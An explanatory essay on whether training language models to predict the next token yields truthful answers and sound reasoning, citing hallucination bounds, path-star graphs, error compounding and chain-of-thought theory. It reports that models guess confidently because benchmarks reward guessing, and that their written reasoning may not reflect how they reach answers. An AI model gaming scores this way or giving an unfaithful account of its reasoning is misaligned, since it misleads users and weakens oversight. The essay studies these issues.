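L(q) − L(p) = Σ p(x) ln (p(x)/q(x)).

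This is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. (The proof uses the fact that ln t is never greater than t − 1. It follows that Σ p(x) ln (q(x)/p(x)), which is the extra loss with its sign reversed, can't exceed Σ q(x) − Σ p(x), and that is at most zero.)

Suppose 70% of texts about whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon say that it is, and 30% correctly say that it isn't. For simplicity, count each answer as one token. A model that matches these proportions has an average loss of 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204, or about 0.61 nats. A model that gives 99% to the truth and 1% to the falsehood has an average loss of 0.7 × 4.605 + 0.3 × 0.010, or about 3.2 nats. If pretraining started from the second model, it would change the weights to make the falsehood more probable.

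Suppose the text is "4,271 + 3,586 =" and people write the correct answer to sums like this 99% of the time. A model that can add might give 99% to 7,857 and divide the remaining 1% evenly among the other 8,999 four-digit numbers. Its average loss is about 0.15 nats. A model that can't add and gives each of the 9,000 four-digit numbers the same probability has a loss of ln 9,000, or about 9.1 nats.

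| What people write | What the model does | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 70% give the falsehood, 30% the truth | Matches those proportions | 0.61 nats |
| 70% give the falsehood, 30% the truth | Gives 99% to the truth | 3.23 nats |
| 99% of sums are right | Adds, and spreads 1% over the wrong answers | 0.15 nats |
| 99% of sums are right | Treats all four-digit answers alike | 9.10 nats |

The same formula therefore favours both a falsehood about the Great Wall and a correct method for addition. Writers are much more reliable about sums than about the Great Wall, and one rule covers every sum. More than 30 million sums of two four-digit numbers have a four-digit answer. A model that had memorised a million of them would have to guess the rest, whereas a model that had learned to add would do well on all of them.

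Even with sums, the loss is lowest for a model that reproduces what people write, including their mistakes. Suppose everyone who gets 4,271 + 3,586 wrong forgets to carry the 1 and writes 7,757. A model that assigns its remaining 1% of probability to that answer lowers its loss from 0.15 to about 0.06 nats. The best predictor of human arithmetic would be able to add and also to predict the mistakes people make.

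The falsehood about the Great Wall is presumably rarer in astronauts' memoirs than in lists of amazing facts, so a model can get its loss below 0.61 by learning which kinds of text tend to get the matter right. That knowledge is useful to anyone who wants the truth, but the loss falls just as much when the model uses it to predict the falsehood in a list of amazing facts.

The training claim is therefore correct about what the loss measures, but it is easy to infer too much from it. When writers are reliable and their answers follow a rule, a model can greatly reduce its loss by learning the rule.

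### Whether good prediction requires understanding

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has used a detective novel to argue that good prediction requires understanding. On the last page, the detective is about to name the murderer, and a reader has to work out who did it to predict the next word well. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website for the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same kind of argument about an interview with a physics professor. The professor thinks in silence and then gives an answer that has never appeared before. Predicting that answer means predicting how the professor will understand the question and what physics they will apply. The page concludes that an AI that could do this must be able to reason about new questions in physics at least as well as the professor.

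The conclusion follows if the AI can predict such answers, but nothing in the argument shows that training will produce an AI that can. Pretraining lowers the average loss over all tokens, and very few tokens depend on solving a murder. If a novel has 100,000 tokens and six suspects, a model that gives each suspect equal probability has a loss of ln 6, or about 1.8 nats, on the murderer's name. Solving the crime would lower the average loss on the novel by less than 0.00002 nats per token. A model could also get part of that gain without solving the crime, for instance by learning that the murderer is rarely the first person the police arrest.

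Defenders of the argument can reply that the same skills help with many other texts, such as court judgments and histories, and that once a model has learned grammar, common facts and the habits of crime writers, it has to learn harder skills to lower the loss further. This is a reasonable account of why prediction might lead to reasoning as models grow. How far it has done so in a particular model is an empirical question, which a description of a perfect predictor can't settle.

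The professor example also does not refute the training claim. If the professor makes a mistake, the best prediction is the mistake. A system might need an excellent grasp of physics to predict what a confused physicist will say, and pretraining would reward it for predicting the confused statement.

Another version of the argument treats prediction as compression. Using Claude Shannon's work, engineers can store a token in about −log₂ q bits, where q is the probability a model gives it, so a better predictor makes smaller files. Grégoire Delétang and co-authors have developed this connection between prediction and compression for language models. A file of answers to a million sums like the one above takes up about 1.6 megabytes with the model that guesses and about 27 kilobytes with the model that adds. Almost all of the reduction comes from knowing how to add, and it's natural to say that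 the smaller file depends on understanding the sums.

Compression rewards finding any regularity that shortens the stored text, including the rules of arithmetic and logic as well as popular errors. A compressed file must reproduce the original exactly, including misprints, so the best compressor for a library would store its falsehoods as efficiently as its truths. Some truths can't be compressed by any rule. For example, knowing one town clerk's birthday doesn't help predict the next clerk's.

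In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that prediction describes how training shaped a model, and that people who call the model "just" a next-token predictor confuse this with what it does. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone solving an equation isn't thinking about either. At a lower level, according to the neuroscience theory of predictive coding, the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input, which Alexander regards as a close analogue of next-token prediction. On that theory, a child learns to add partly because addition predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is", but an adult doing sums carries the one without considering what anyone is likely to say.

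His best evidence concerns a task that really is token prediction. Researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The network has to track the number of characters already in the line and compare it with the line width. It represents the count as a position on a curve that winds through six dimensions, and makes the comparison by an operation that amounts to rotating one curve against another. This is very different from looking up how often a line break follows a particular word.

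The example shows that next-token training can produce a network that calculates, so it is wrong to infer from the objective that the network can only consult word frequencies. Millière and Buckner call this kind of mistake the redescription fallacy. But if we can't infer from the objective what goes on inside a model, we can't infer that the model reasons well either. Alexander writes that the inside "probably looks like a world-model", and a network that counts characters is only modest evidence for that.

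People and language models also get different evidence about their predictions, and the difference matters for truth. Someone who expects a tiger to be friendly gets evidence from how the tiger behaves, while a model that predicts the sentence "tigers are friendly" gets evidence only about whether an author wrote it. If 70% of authors were wrong about tigers, agreeing with them would lower the model's loss but not the person's prediction error. Alexander lists the difference between tokens and sense data among the critics' arguments he has yet to answer.

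*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) describes a language model as a Markov process, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. The model repeatedly applies the same function to the text so far. If it always picks the most probable token, and "sat" is the most probable token after "The cat", then the prompts "The cat" and "The cat sat" lead to the same text. The paper holds that "reasoning" is a feature of the output's format and has nothing to do with the logic of the system that produces it.

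The description is accurate, but it also fits systems that nobody would call illogical. A long-division program writes each digit by applying a fixed procedure to what is already on the page, so it too is a Markov process, and its answers are correct because the procedure is. Next-token prediction can just as easily be described in terms of logic. Tarau (2026), in *On the (Intuitionistic) Logic of Next-Token Prediction*, represents each prediction as an application of modus ponens, the rule that B follows from A and "A ⇒ B", so the step from "the cat" to "sits" counts as an inference. We can't predict from either description whether a model will write "hence 8 divides p" in a proof about √8.

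### Why matching true text still produces falsehoods

The falsehoods discussed so far come from the people who wrote the training text. Even when developers train only on true statements, real models produce errors that no author made, because they learn from a limited amount of text. A perfect predictor of such text would never produce a falsehood, because it would give every falsehood a probability of zero.

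Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove a lower bound on how often this happens. They divide all plausible texts into valid ones, V, and errors, E, and assume that the training text contains no errors. The quantity they want is err, the probability that the model generates something in E. To estimate it they turn the model into a classifier. The classifier receives texts that come half the time from the training distribution and half the time at random from E. It accepts a text as valid if the model gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If err_iiv is the share of texts that this "is it valid?" classifier gets wrong, then

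err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Roughly, a model that can't tell valid statements from errors will generate errors. The last two terms are corrections. |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. δ measures how badly the model is calibrated, meaning how far its probabilities depart from the frequencies in the text. The calculation compares the total probability the model gives to all the texts the classifier accepts with their total probability in the training distribution.

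For example, suppose a woman's birthday appears nowhere in the training text and the model has to complete "She was born on". Its best option is to give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold for acceptance is 1/364. Every date's probability is just below that, so the classifier rejects them all. It is right about the errors and wrong about the true date, which makes err_iiv one half. No date passes the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, almost exactly the same as the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

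A model could avoid the error by answering "I don't know", but this would change δ. If the texts always give a date and the model never does, δ is 1, and the bound no longer implies any errors. But such a model gives zero probability to what people actually write, so its cross-entropy is infinite. The proof uses a milder version of this penalty. If δ isn't zero, multiplying the probabilities of all the accepted texts by some constant, then rescaling so that everything adds up to 1, lowers the loss. Pretraining therefore tends to make δ small, and when δ is small the model can't avoid the errors that the bound implies.

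For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues show that the rate of false answers should be at least about as high as the share of training facts that appear exactly once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much remained unseen. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, before correction terms. One of these terms is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. With a million examples it is 0.12, which lowers the guaranteed minimum error rate to about 8%. With a hundred million examples, the minimum is about 18%. Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments by other researchers largely corroborate the relationship. They also point out that models rarely make mistakes about capital cities, which texts mention repeatedly.

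The result applies only to facts that a model can't work out from other facts. Models also invent books and articles, even though most real titles appear in many places. The researchers suspect this happens because neural networks are a poor way to store a list of titles. Their earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), gives an example of an error with another cause. DeepSeek-V3, asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3, probably because it receives the word in chunks such as "D" and "EEP" rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

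These limits matter for proof. Whether 8 must divide p when it divides p² follows from rules that appear throughout the training text, so it isn't an arbitrary fact like a birthday, and the bound gives no reason to expect a model to get it wrong. A particular network might still fail to learn the rules, but only testing could show that.

Kalai and colleagues also argue that the errors come from fitting probabilities to text, not from predicting one word at a time. Their proof holds for any system that fits its probabilities to a body of text, whatever order it produces the words in, and they remark that human speakers also produce one word at a time. If they are right, critics who stress the word "next" in "next-token prediction" are mistaken about what causes the errors.

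Kalai and colleagues also don't think such errors are inevitable in a finished system. A program that used a database of answers and a calculator, and output "I don't know" to everything else, would never produce a falsehood. Developers could train models to abstain in the same way, but Kalai and colleagues think they have too little incentive because of how the field scores models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, while abstaining scores zero. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini because it gets slightly more answers right, although it gets more than three-quarters of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors. Of ten popular benchmarks examined in the preprint, only one gave any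 credit for admitting uncertainty.

They propose taking points off for errors and stating the penalty in the question. If the penalty is t/(1 − t) points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is greater than t. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, and an answer that is 75% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0. They tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, together with a simple safeguard: the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered Gemini's score from 0.71 to 0.61, because the model abstained on some questions it would have got right. When the question stated a penalty of one point per error, the safeguard raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55. With penalties of 3 and 9 points and no safeguard, all four models scored below zero, so they would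 have done better by never answering.

The negative scores are good evidence that these models answer too readily even when the instructions state the penalty for an error. They don't show how much of this comes from pretraining rather than from later training that developers adjust according to test scores. Three of the four researchers list OpenAI as an affiliation, and the company has some interest in an explanation that attributes the problem to the tests as well as the models, though this doesn't affect the arithmetic of guessing.

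### Improbable answers

Training a model to predict the next word can affect how it behaves on other tasks, even if prediction is, as Alexander's title says, its job and not its species. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) set out to predict these effects. They reasoned that a system shaped by next-token prediction should do better when the task is common, when the input is probable and when the correct output is probable, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant because the input fixes the answer.

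"Embers of Autoregression" reports tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, which found the predicted effects of probability on accuracy. One task was to decode a simple cipher, such as one that replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an improbable one. A program that carried out the decoding procedure would do equally well on both, because the procedure is the same.

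This could happen if the network decodes imperfectly and then leans towards familiar words. Suppose its calculation favours a rare word over a common one by 4 to 1, but the common word turns up ten times as often in such sentences. Combining the two gives odds of 10 to 4 in favour of the common word. This is a sensible way to treat uncertain evidence when predicting what people write, but in decoding a cipher it replaces the right word with a more common one. The faulty proof that √8 is irrational could arise in the same way, since "hence 2 divides p" and "hence 3 divides p" are familiar lines from textbooks and "hence 8 divides p" has the same form.

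McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated the study with OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason. It did better than the earlier models, but it was still more accurate on probable examples and tasks, and it used fewer reasoning tokens on them. The researchers concluded that training for reasoning can reduce this sensitivity to probability but might not remove it completely. The study did not measure the effect in the models of 2026.

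These experiments are better evidence than a list of failures because the researchers derived the pattern from the training objective before they looked for it. GPT-4 seems to have learned some of the procedure but applied it unreliably. It decoded 13% of the improbable messages, which are unlikely to appear anywhere in its training data. A system that only matched text would probably not have done that, so the experiments do not show that the models only match text. People also misread unlikely words as likely ones, so the pattern is not unique to machines. It is still evidence against any claim that GPT-4 had a method for ciphers that worked regardless of content. Linzen wants that kind of reliability from a reasoning system, and a proof requires it.

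### A puzzle that the training fails to teach

Lack of practice is an obvious explanation for the cipher results, since any learner does worse on unfamiliar material. Enough examples of the right kind might fix that problem. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) describe a simple puzzle that models fail even with enough such examples.

Bachmann and Nagarajan ask whether training always teaches a model to predict each token well. They begin with the standard defence of next-token prediction, which rests on the chain rule of probability. The probability of a sequence equals the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. A good enough next-token predictor could therefore produce any kind of text, including text that takes planning. Critics often answer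 that small errors multiply over a long output, but they still assume that the model has learned to predict each token well.

Their puzzle uses a "path-star" graph, in which several separate paths lead outwards from one central point. Here is a small example with three paths:

- 12 → 40 → 7 → 88
- 12 → 31 → 65 → 9
- 12 → 54 → 23 → 70

The model gets the paths as nine individual links in random order (65 → 9, 12 → 40, 23 → 70 and so on), followed by the starting point, 12, and the goal, 9. It has to write the path between them: 12, 31, 65, 9. The easy method is to work backwards. Only one link leads to 9, and it comes from 65. Only one leads to 65, and it comes from 31. The link to 31 comes from 12, the starting point. Reversing this chain gives the answer.

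During training, the model is given the correct earlier numbers when it predicts each number in the answer, even if it would have written different ones. In this puzzle, those correct numbers reveal most of the solution. This method is called teacher forcing, and pretraining uses it too, since the model predicts each token of a text from what the author actually wrote before it.

| Number to predict | What the model sees of the answer | What it needs to do |
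|---|---|---|
| 31 | 12 | Trace the path back from 9 |
| 65 | 12, 31 | Find the link that starts at 31 |
| 9 | 12, 31, 65 | Find the link that starts at 65 |

The model soon learns to predict 65 and 9 by looking up the next link. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues. Once the model has learned the shortcut, these predictions have almost no loss left, so it learns nothing more from them. Only the first step, 31, still requires tracing the path backwards. To get it right, the model has to combine several look-ups. A single wrong look-up leads to an unrelated number, so the loss is no lower when most of them are right than when none are. If the model had ten candidate operations for each of five steps, it would have to search 100,000 combinations without any sign that it was getting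 closer.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks on 200,000 of these puzzles until the networks answered every training example correctly, then tested them on new puzzles of the same shape with different numbers. With d paths to choose from, the networks found the right one about once in d attempts, the same rate as random guessing. This happened with a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) trained from scratch, with a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and with Mamba, which has a different design. To confirm the explanation, the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first step and let the networks continue. In nearly every setting, the networks followed that path to its end almost without error, whether or not it led to the goal.

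Two changes to the training support their account. In the first, the researchers replaced the revealed numbers of the correct answer with a meaningless symbol, so the network had to predict the whole path from the list of links. This was usually too hard, and the networks couldn't learn even the training examples. On some of the easier graphs, though, they learned to solve new puzzles, and they learned the later steps of the path before the earlier ones, as one would expect if they were working backwards from the goal. In the second, the researchers kept teacher forcing but had the networks write the path in reverse, from 9 to 12. Each step then needed only one look-up, and even networks trained from scratch solved the puzzle.

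In the path-star puzzle, the correct path has the lowest loss, unlike in the Great Wall case, where repeating a popular error does. A network that guesses among three paths has an extra loss of ln 3, or 1.1 nats, on every new puzzle, yet training still doesn't find the method that produces the right answer. So the argument that a model must have learned something because it would lower the loss is incomplete, including in the detective novel example.

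The networks that succeeded with reversed paths were also trained by next-token prediction, which limits what critics can conclude from the experiment. The order of the text made the difference, and proofs are often written in the harder order. Euclid proves that there are infinitely many primes by first supposing that there are only finitely many, then multiplying them all together and adding 1. The reader learns why only later, when it turns out that none of those primes divides the result. A model in training can predict the later lines fairly easily once the text has given that number. Choosing the number is the hard part, as choosing 31 was. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that stories cause similar trouble when they open with a conflict and explain its backstory later, because the author has to decide on the backstory first. They didn't test this, and experiments on graphs can't establish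 that proofs cause the same trouble either.

Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks were small by current standards and had to write the first step of the path immediately. The backward path, they note, would have served as a chain of thought if the network could have written it down before answering. A model that first wrote "9 comes from 65, 65 comes from 31, 31 comes from 12" would be solving the reversed puzzle, which even the networks trained from scratch could learn.

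## Reasoning written out step by step

Each step of a long deduction may be as simple as a look-up in the path-star puzzle, but there may be thousands of steps, and a single error can invalidate the conclusion.

### Whether errors multiply

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who then also worked at Meta, argued in *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), a lecture at Harvard, that models which write one token after another can't produce long correct answers. He supposed that each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. If nothing brings the text back, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

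P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrong (e = 0.001), about 37% of 1,000-token answers are free of error. At 10,000 tokens, only about one answer in 22,000 is. LeCun concluded that such models are "doomed" and that the problem isn't fixable "without a major redesign". He was still calling them doomed in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

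The algebra is right, so whether the argument holds depends on its assumptions. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three: the probability of error is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

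Long answers are much more likely to be correct if the model can recover from its errors. Suppose it corrects 99.9% of them. The rate of lasting errors falls from one in a thousand tokens to one in a million, and about 99% of 10,000-token answers are correct. Accuracy still declines with length, to 37% at a million tokens. If the model eventually corrects every error, accuracy stops declining. Suppose the text goes off track with a probability of 0.001 at each token and, once off track, has a probability of 0.05 of returning at each token, so that recovery takes 20 tokens on average. In the long run, the share of the text that is off track stays at 0.001/(0.001 + 0.05), or about 2%. Miranda proposes testing a two-state model of this kind against LeCun's formula, using systems whose output a strict checker such as Lean can verify, but reports no results.

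A model can recover from a mistake because it reads its own earlier text before writing each new token. A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed* pointed out that a model can write down a wrong answer and then revise it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. This argument applies only to the final answer, not to the intermediate lines. A mistake that the model corrects in its chain of thought does no harm, but every line of the proof it finally presents has to be right.

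Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object instead to treating all tokens alike. From other people's measurements, they estimate that only 5% to 10% of tokens, the critical ones, depend on distant context, and they expect errors on the rest to become very rare as text accumulates. But if 9% of the tokens carry LeCun's error rate and the others carry none, 41% of answers are correct at 10,000 tokens and only about one in 8,000 at 100,000 tokens. The decline is still exponential unless the number of critical tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues offer this slower growth as a hypothesis and haven't fitted it to data. It is plausible for an essay that settles its main facts early, but much less so for a long proof, where nearly every line makes a new inference.

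In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested the independence assumption. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt contained both the dictionary and the procedure, so the model only had to carry the procedure out. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing out steps, even the best model, Qwen3-32B (32 billion weights), made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

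The models also got worse at individual turns as the task went on. The researchers counted an addition as correct if it was right given the previous total, so mistakes carried over from earlier turns can't explain the decline. To find the cause, they rewrote the record of earlier turns. When the record contained no errors, the models were still somewhat less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, and the more errors the researchers inserted, the less accurate the models became. Larger models were just as susceptible. Sinha and colleagues suspect that pretraining is the cause, because it teaches a model to predict how a text is likely to continue, and a text that already contains wrong sums is likely to contain more.

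For those models, LeCun's formula is too optimistic, because one error makes the next more likely. Earlier mistakes in the record didn't affect reasoning models, which also managed far longer tasks in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't carry out even four additions without a chain of thought, whereas its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, managed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

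Sinha and colleagues also rearrange LeCun's formula to calculate how long a task a model can finish. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never repairs an error, it has a 50% chance of completing a task of ln 0.5/ln p steps. That is 69 steps for p = 0.99, 693 for p = 0.999 and 6,931 for p = 0.9999. An improvement too small to notice on a short test can therefore make a task ten times as long feasible. LeCun used this arithmetic to predict failure, but it also explains why long tasks became possible so quickly once models made fewer errors per step.

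### What written steps add to a transformer

LeCun's second objection is that a transformer does the same amount of computation per token whether a question is easy or impossible. A transformer has a fixed number of layers; in the podcast, LeCun mentions 36 or 92. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, drawing on the lists for earlier tokens, and passes the result to the next layer. He regards the fixed computation per token as a sign that the reasoning involved is "very, very primitive".

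The important limit is on how many operations a network can do in sequence, each using the result of the one before. Suppose a ball lies under one of five cups and someone lists a series of swaps, such as "first and fourth, second and fifth". The natural method is to update the ball's position after each swap. A network that has to answer immediately can't do this for a long list because each update depends on the previous one, and the network soon runs out of layers.

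In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Roughly, these are the problems that enough processors working in parallel could solve in a fixed amount of time, however long the input. Transformers have this limit because their designers wanted them to process many tokens in parallel, which makes training on trillions of words practical.

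Writing out the steps loosens the limit. When the model writes "the ball is under cup 4", a result from the top layer becomes part of the input, so the bottom layer can use it for the next swap. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this loosens the limit. In the table, n is the length of the input.

| Number of written steps | What transformers can solve | Example |
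|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Can't follow the ball through lists of every length, unless TC⁰ = NC¹ |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems solvable with memory proportional to log n | Can't always tell whether a route joins two points in a network of one-way links, unless L = NL |
| Proportional to n | Everything a finite-state machine can do, and at most the "context-sensitive" languages | Can follow the ball through a list of any length |
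| Any fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems in P, which an ordinary computer can solve in time bounded by a power of n | Can decide what follows from a set of if–then rules |

The conditions beginning with "unless" refer to equalities between classes of problems that most computer scientists believe to be false but nobody has disproved. Behind the table is a general result,

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²),

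where TIME(t) contains the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t steps, and CoT(t) those that some transformer can solve by writing about t tokens. (The right-hand side ignores logarithmic factors.) In plain words, a transformer can imitate t steps of any computer program by writing about t tokens, and an ordinary computer can imitate the transformer without taking vastly longer.

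The last row of the table matters most for deduction. Horn-clause satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether a contradiction follows from some facts and a list of rules of the form "if A and B, then C". You can solve it by applying modus ponens repeatedly and recording each new conclusion, but nobody knows how to solve all such problems in a few parallel rounds. A transformer can solve every case if it writes out enough steps, but one that answers immediately can't unless P is no larger than TC⁰.

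Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, have since shown that transformers can always solve new problems if their step limit is raised enough. Raising any reasonable limit r(n) that is at least n, the input length, to r(n)^(1+ε) is enough for any ε above zero. For example, a transformer that may write n^1.01 tokens can solve some problems that no transformer limited to a fixed multiple of n can solve. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that transformers with no step limit can imitate any Turing machine.

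These theorems answer LeCun's objection in principle. The computation per token is constant, but a reasoning model can write more tokens for a harder problem. LeCun acknowledged in the same interview that total computation is "proportional to number of token produced".

The theorems concern inputs of unlimited length, so they don't imply that a network with 92 layers must fail on 50 swaps. The network could in principle combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, handling 1,000 swaps in about ten rounds. The positive results use an idealised transformer whose attention gives equal weight to every token it doesn't ignore, and whose numerical precision grows slowly with the length of the text. Most importantly, these results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. In the path-star experiments, training failed to find a method that the same networks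 could learn when the path was reversed.

### Whether a finite machine can be logical

Bertram Højer, a computer scientist at the IT University of Copenhagen, draws a more sceptical conclusion in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, the paper that describes a language model as a Markov process. He adds that the process is finite because the model has a finite vocabulary and can take in only a limited number of tokens at a time. He infers that any logic in the model's output reflects regularities in the training text, which the model reproduces without a guarantee of consistency.

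As the long-division program showed, a Markov process can be perfectly logical, and this remains true if the process is finite. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window of 100,000 tokens has 10^500,000 possible full contexts. A laptop with eight gigabytes of memory has 2^64,000,000,000 possible memory states, and if nobody touches the keyboard, its next state depends only on the present one. In principle, someone could list the successor of every state. Yet the same laptop can run Lean, so we can't use the description "finite Markov process" to distinguish systems that obey logic from systems that don't.

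Højer also argues, without relying on finiteness, that nothing in the architecture or the training objective forces a language model to treat logically equivalent inputs alike, whereas Lean's programmers wrote the rules of inference into it. He is right, and he suggests a way to measure how much this matters. A model satisfies a rule such as modus ponens to within δ if, whenever a conclusion follows from the text by that rule, the model gives it a probability of at least 1 − δ. If Lean's program has no bugs, δ is zero for the rules it checks. Højer expects δ to be greater than zero for language models and thinks that measuring it would show only how stable a model is.

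That stability matters a great deal to anyone who wants to rely on a model's deductions. A model that draws each inference correctly with probability 0.999, and never repairs a slip, has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 of them, as in LeCun's formula. Measuring δ on unfamiliar material would give direct evidence about the performance claim, that models can't reason or prove reliably, whereas the model's finite context is no evidence either way.

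### The Tower of Hanoi

The most prominent experiment on long deductions used puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. "The Illusion of Thinking" (2025), by researchers at Apple, reported that reasoning models solved such puzzles up to a certain size and then failed. According to Quanta Magazine, the phrase that stuck was "complete accuracy collapse".

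The shortest solution to the puzzle with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. The following table applies LeCun's formula to a hypothetical solver that gets each move right with probability 0.999 and never corrects a mistake.

| Disks | Moves | Probability of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
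| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

This solver appears to collapse between 8 and 12 disks, although its understanding of the puzzle doesn't change. A steep fall in accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the method. Sinha and colleagues interpret the Apple results this way. They note that the models followed the correct plan for many moves before going wrong, and conclude that the models had the plan but failed to carry it out.

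Other critics replied that a complete list of moves can exceed the number of tokens a model may output. If a move takes ten tokens, a solution for 10 disks needs about 10,000 tokens and one for 15 disks about 330,000. The output limit explains any failure on a puzzle whose solution wouldn't fit, but not failures on smaller puzzles. Assessing the reply therefore requires comparing the length of each solution with the model's limit.

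Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have the training quirk he blames for the failures. The article gives no figures, and Bubeck works for the company that sells the models. He also said that revisiting the results would be interesting, which suggests he wasn't citing a published repeat of the experiment. His claim has some independent support from a test by Sinha and colleagues, in which GPT-5, an earlier model, carried out more than 2,100 additions, about as many steps as 11 disks require. But keeping a running total is a different task from moving disks under a constraint, so the test doesn't confirm his claim.

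Listing moves is also a poor test of whether a model can prove something about the puzzle. The proof that the puzzle is solvable with n disks takes only a few lines. One disk is easy. If a player can move n − 1 disks, they can move those to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, and then move the n − 1 disks on top of it. By induction, the method works for every n. A model might write this proof perfectly and still lose its place at move 700, as a mathematician might. The Apple results are therefore much better evidence about whether a model can apply an algorithm reliably, which is Linzen's concern, than about whether it can find or follow a short argument.

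### Whether the steps produce the answer

Reasoning models get more answers right than models that answer immediately, but several experiments suggest that their answers depend less on the reasoning they write than this improvement might lead us to expect.

In 2024 Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman, then all at New York University, showed that a model could do without meaningful steps, using strings of dots in place of a readable chain of thought, according to Quanta Magazine. The dots can help because the network performs a full set of calculations at every position, so adding dots lets it do more calculations in parallel. Merrill told the magazine that nothing guarantees that a chain of thought is "meaningful in any sense".

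His own theorems indicate a limit on how much the dots can help. Every dot is the same, so a dot can't carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom. A row of dots only makes the input longer, and the network remains confined to TC⁰. A model that can solve arbitrarily long versions of the cups problem therefore can't be doing it with dots alone. Its written tokens must record something about the ball, although they could do so in a code that no reader would recognise. The experiment shows that extra tokens can help without meaning anything, but it doesn't show how often the steps written by commercial models work that way.

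In a 2025 experiment, according to Quanta Magazine, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced all the correct reasoning traces in a model's training data with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and the model's performance on a formal reasoning task didn't suffer. When the group trained the model only on correct traces, it still sometimes wrote invalid steps before a correct solution. TechTalks' *Why we misinterpret LLM ‘reasoning’* describes related work that the group cites in a position paper. Models trained on mathematics and programming problems with deliberately wrong worked steps but correct final answers still improved substantially.

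If a model can learn from wrong steps followed by right answers, better answers are no evidence that training has taught it to write valid steps. The position paper adds that reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts such training encourages models to report their reasoning faithfully.

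A model trained on faulty steps may learn something from the final answers, but that doesn't show that models trained on good steps make no use of those steps. To find out whether a particular model uses a particular step, researchers have to alter that step and see what happens to the answer.

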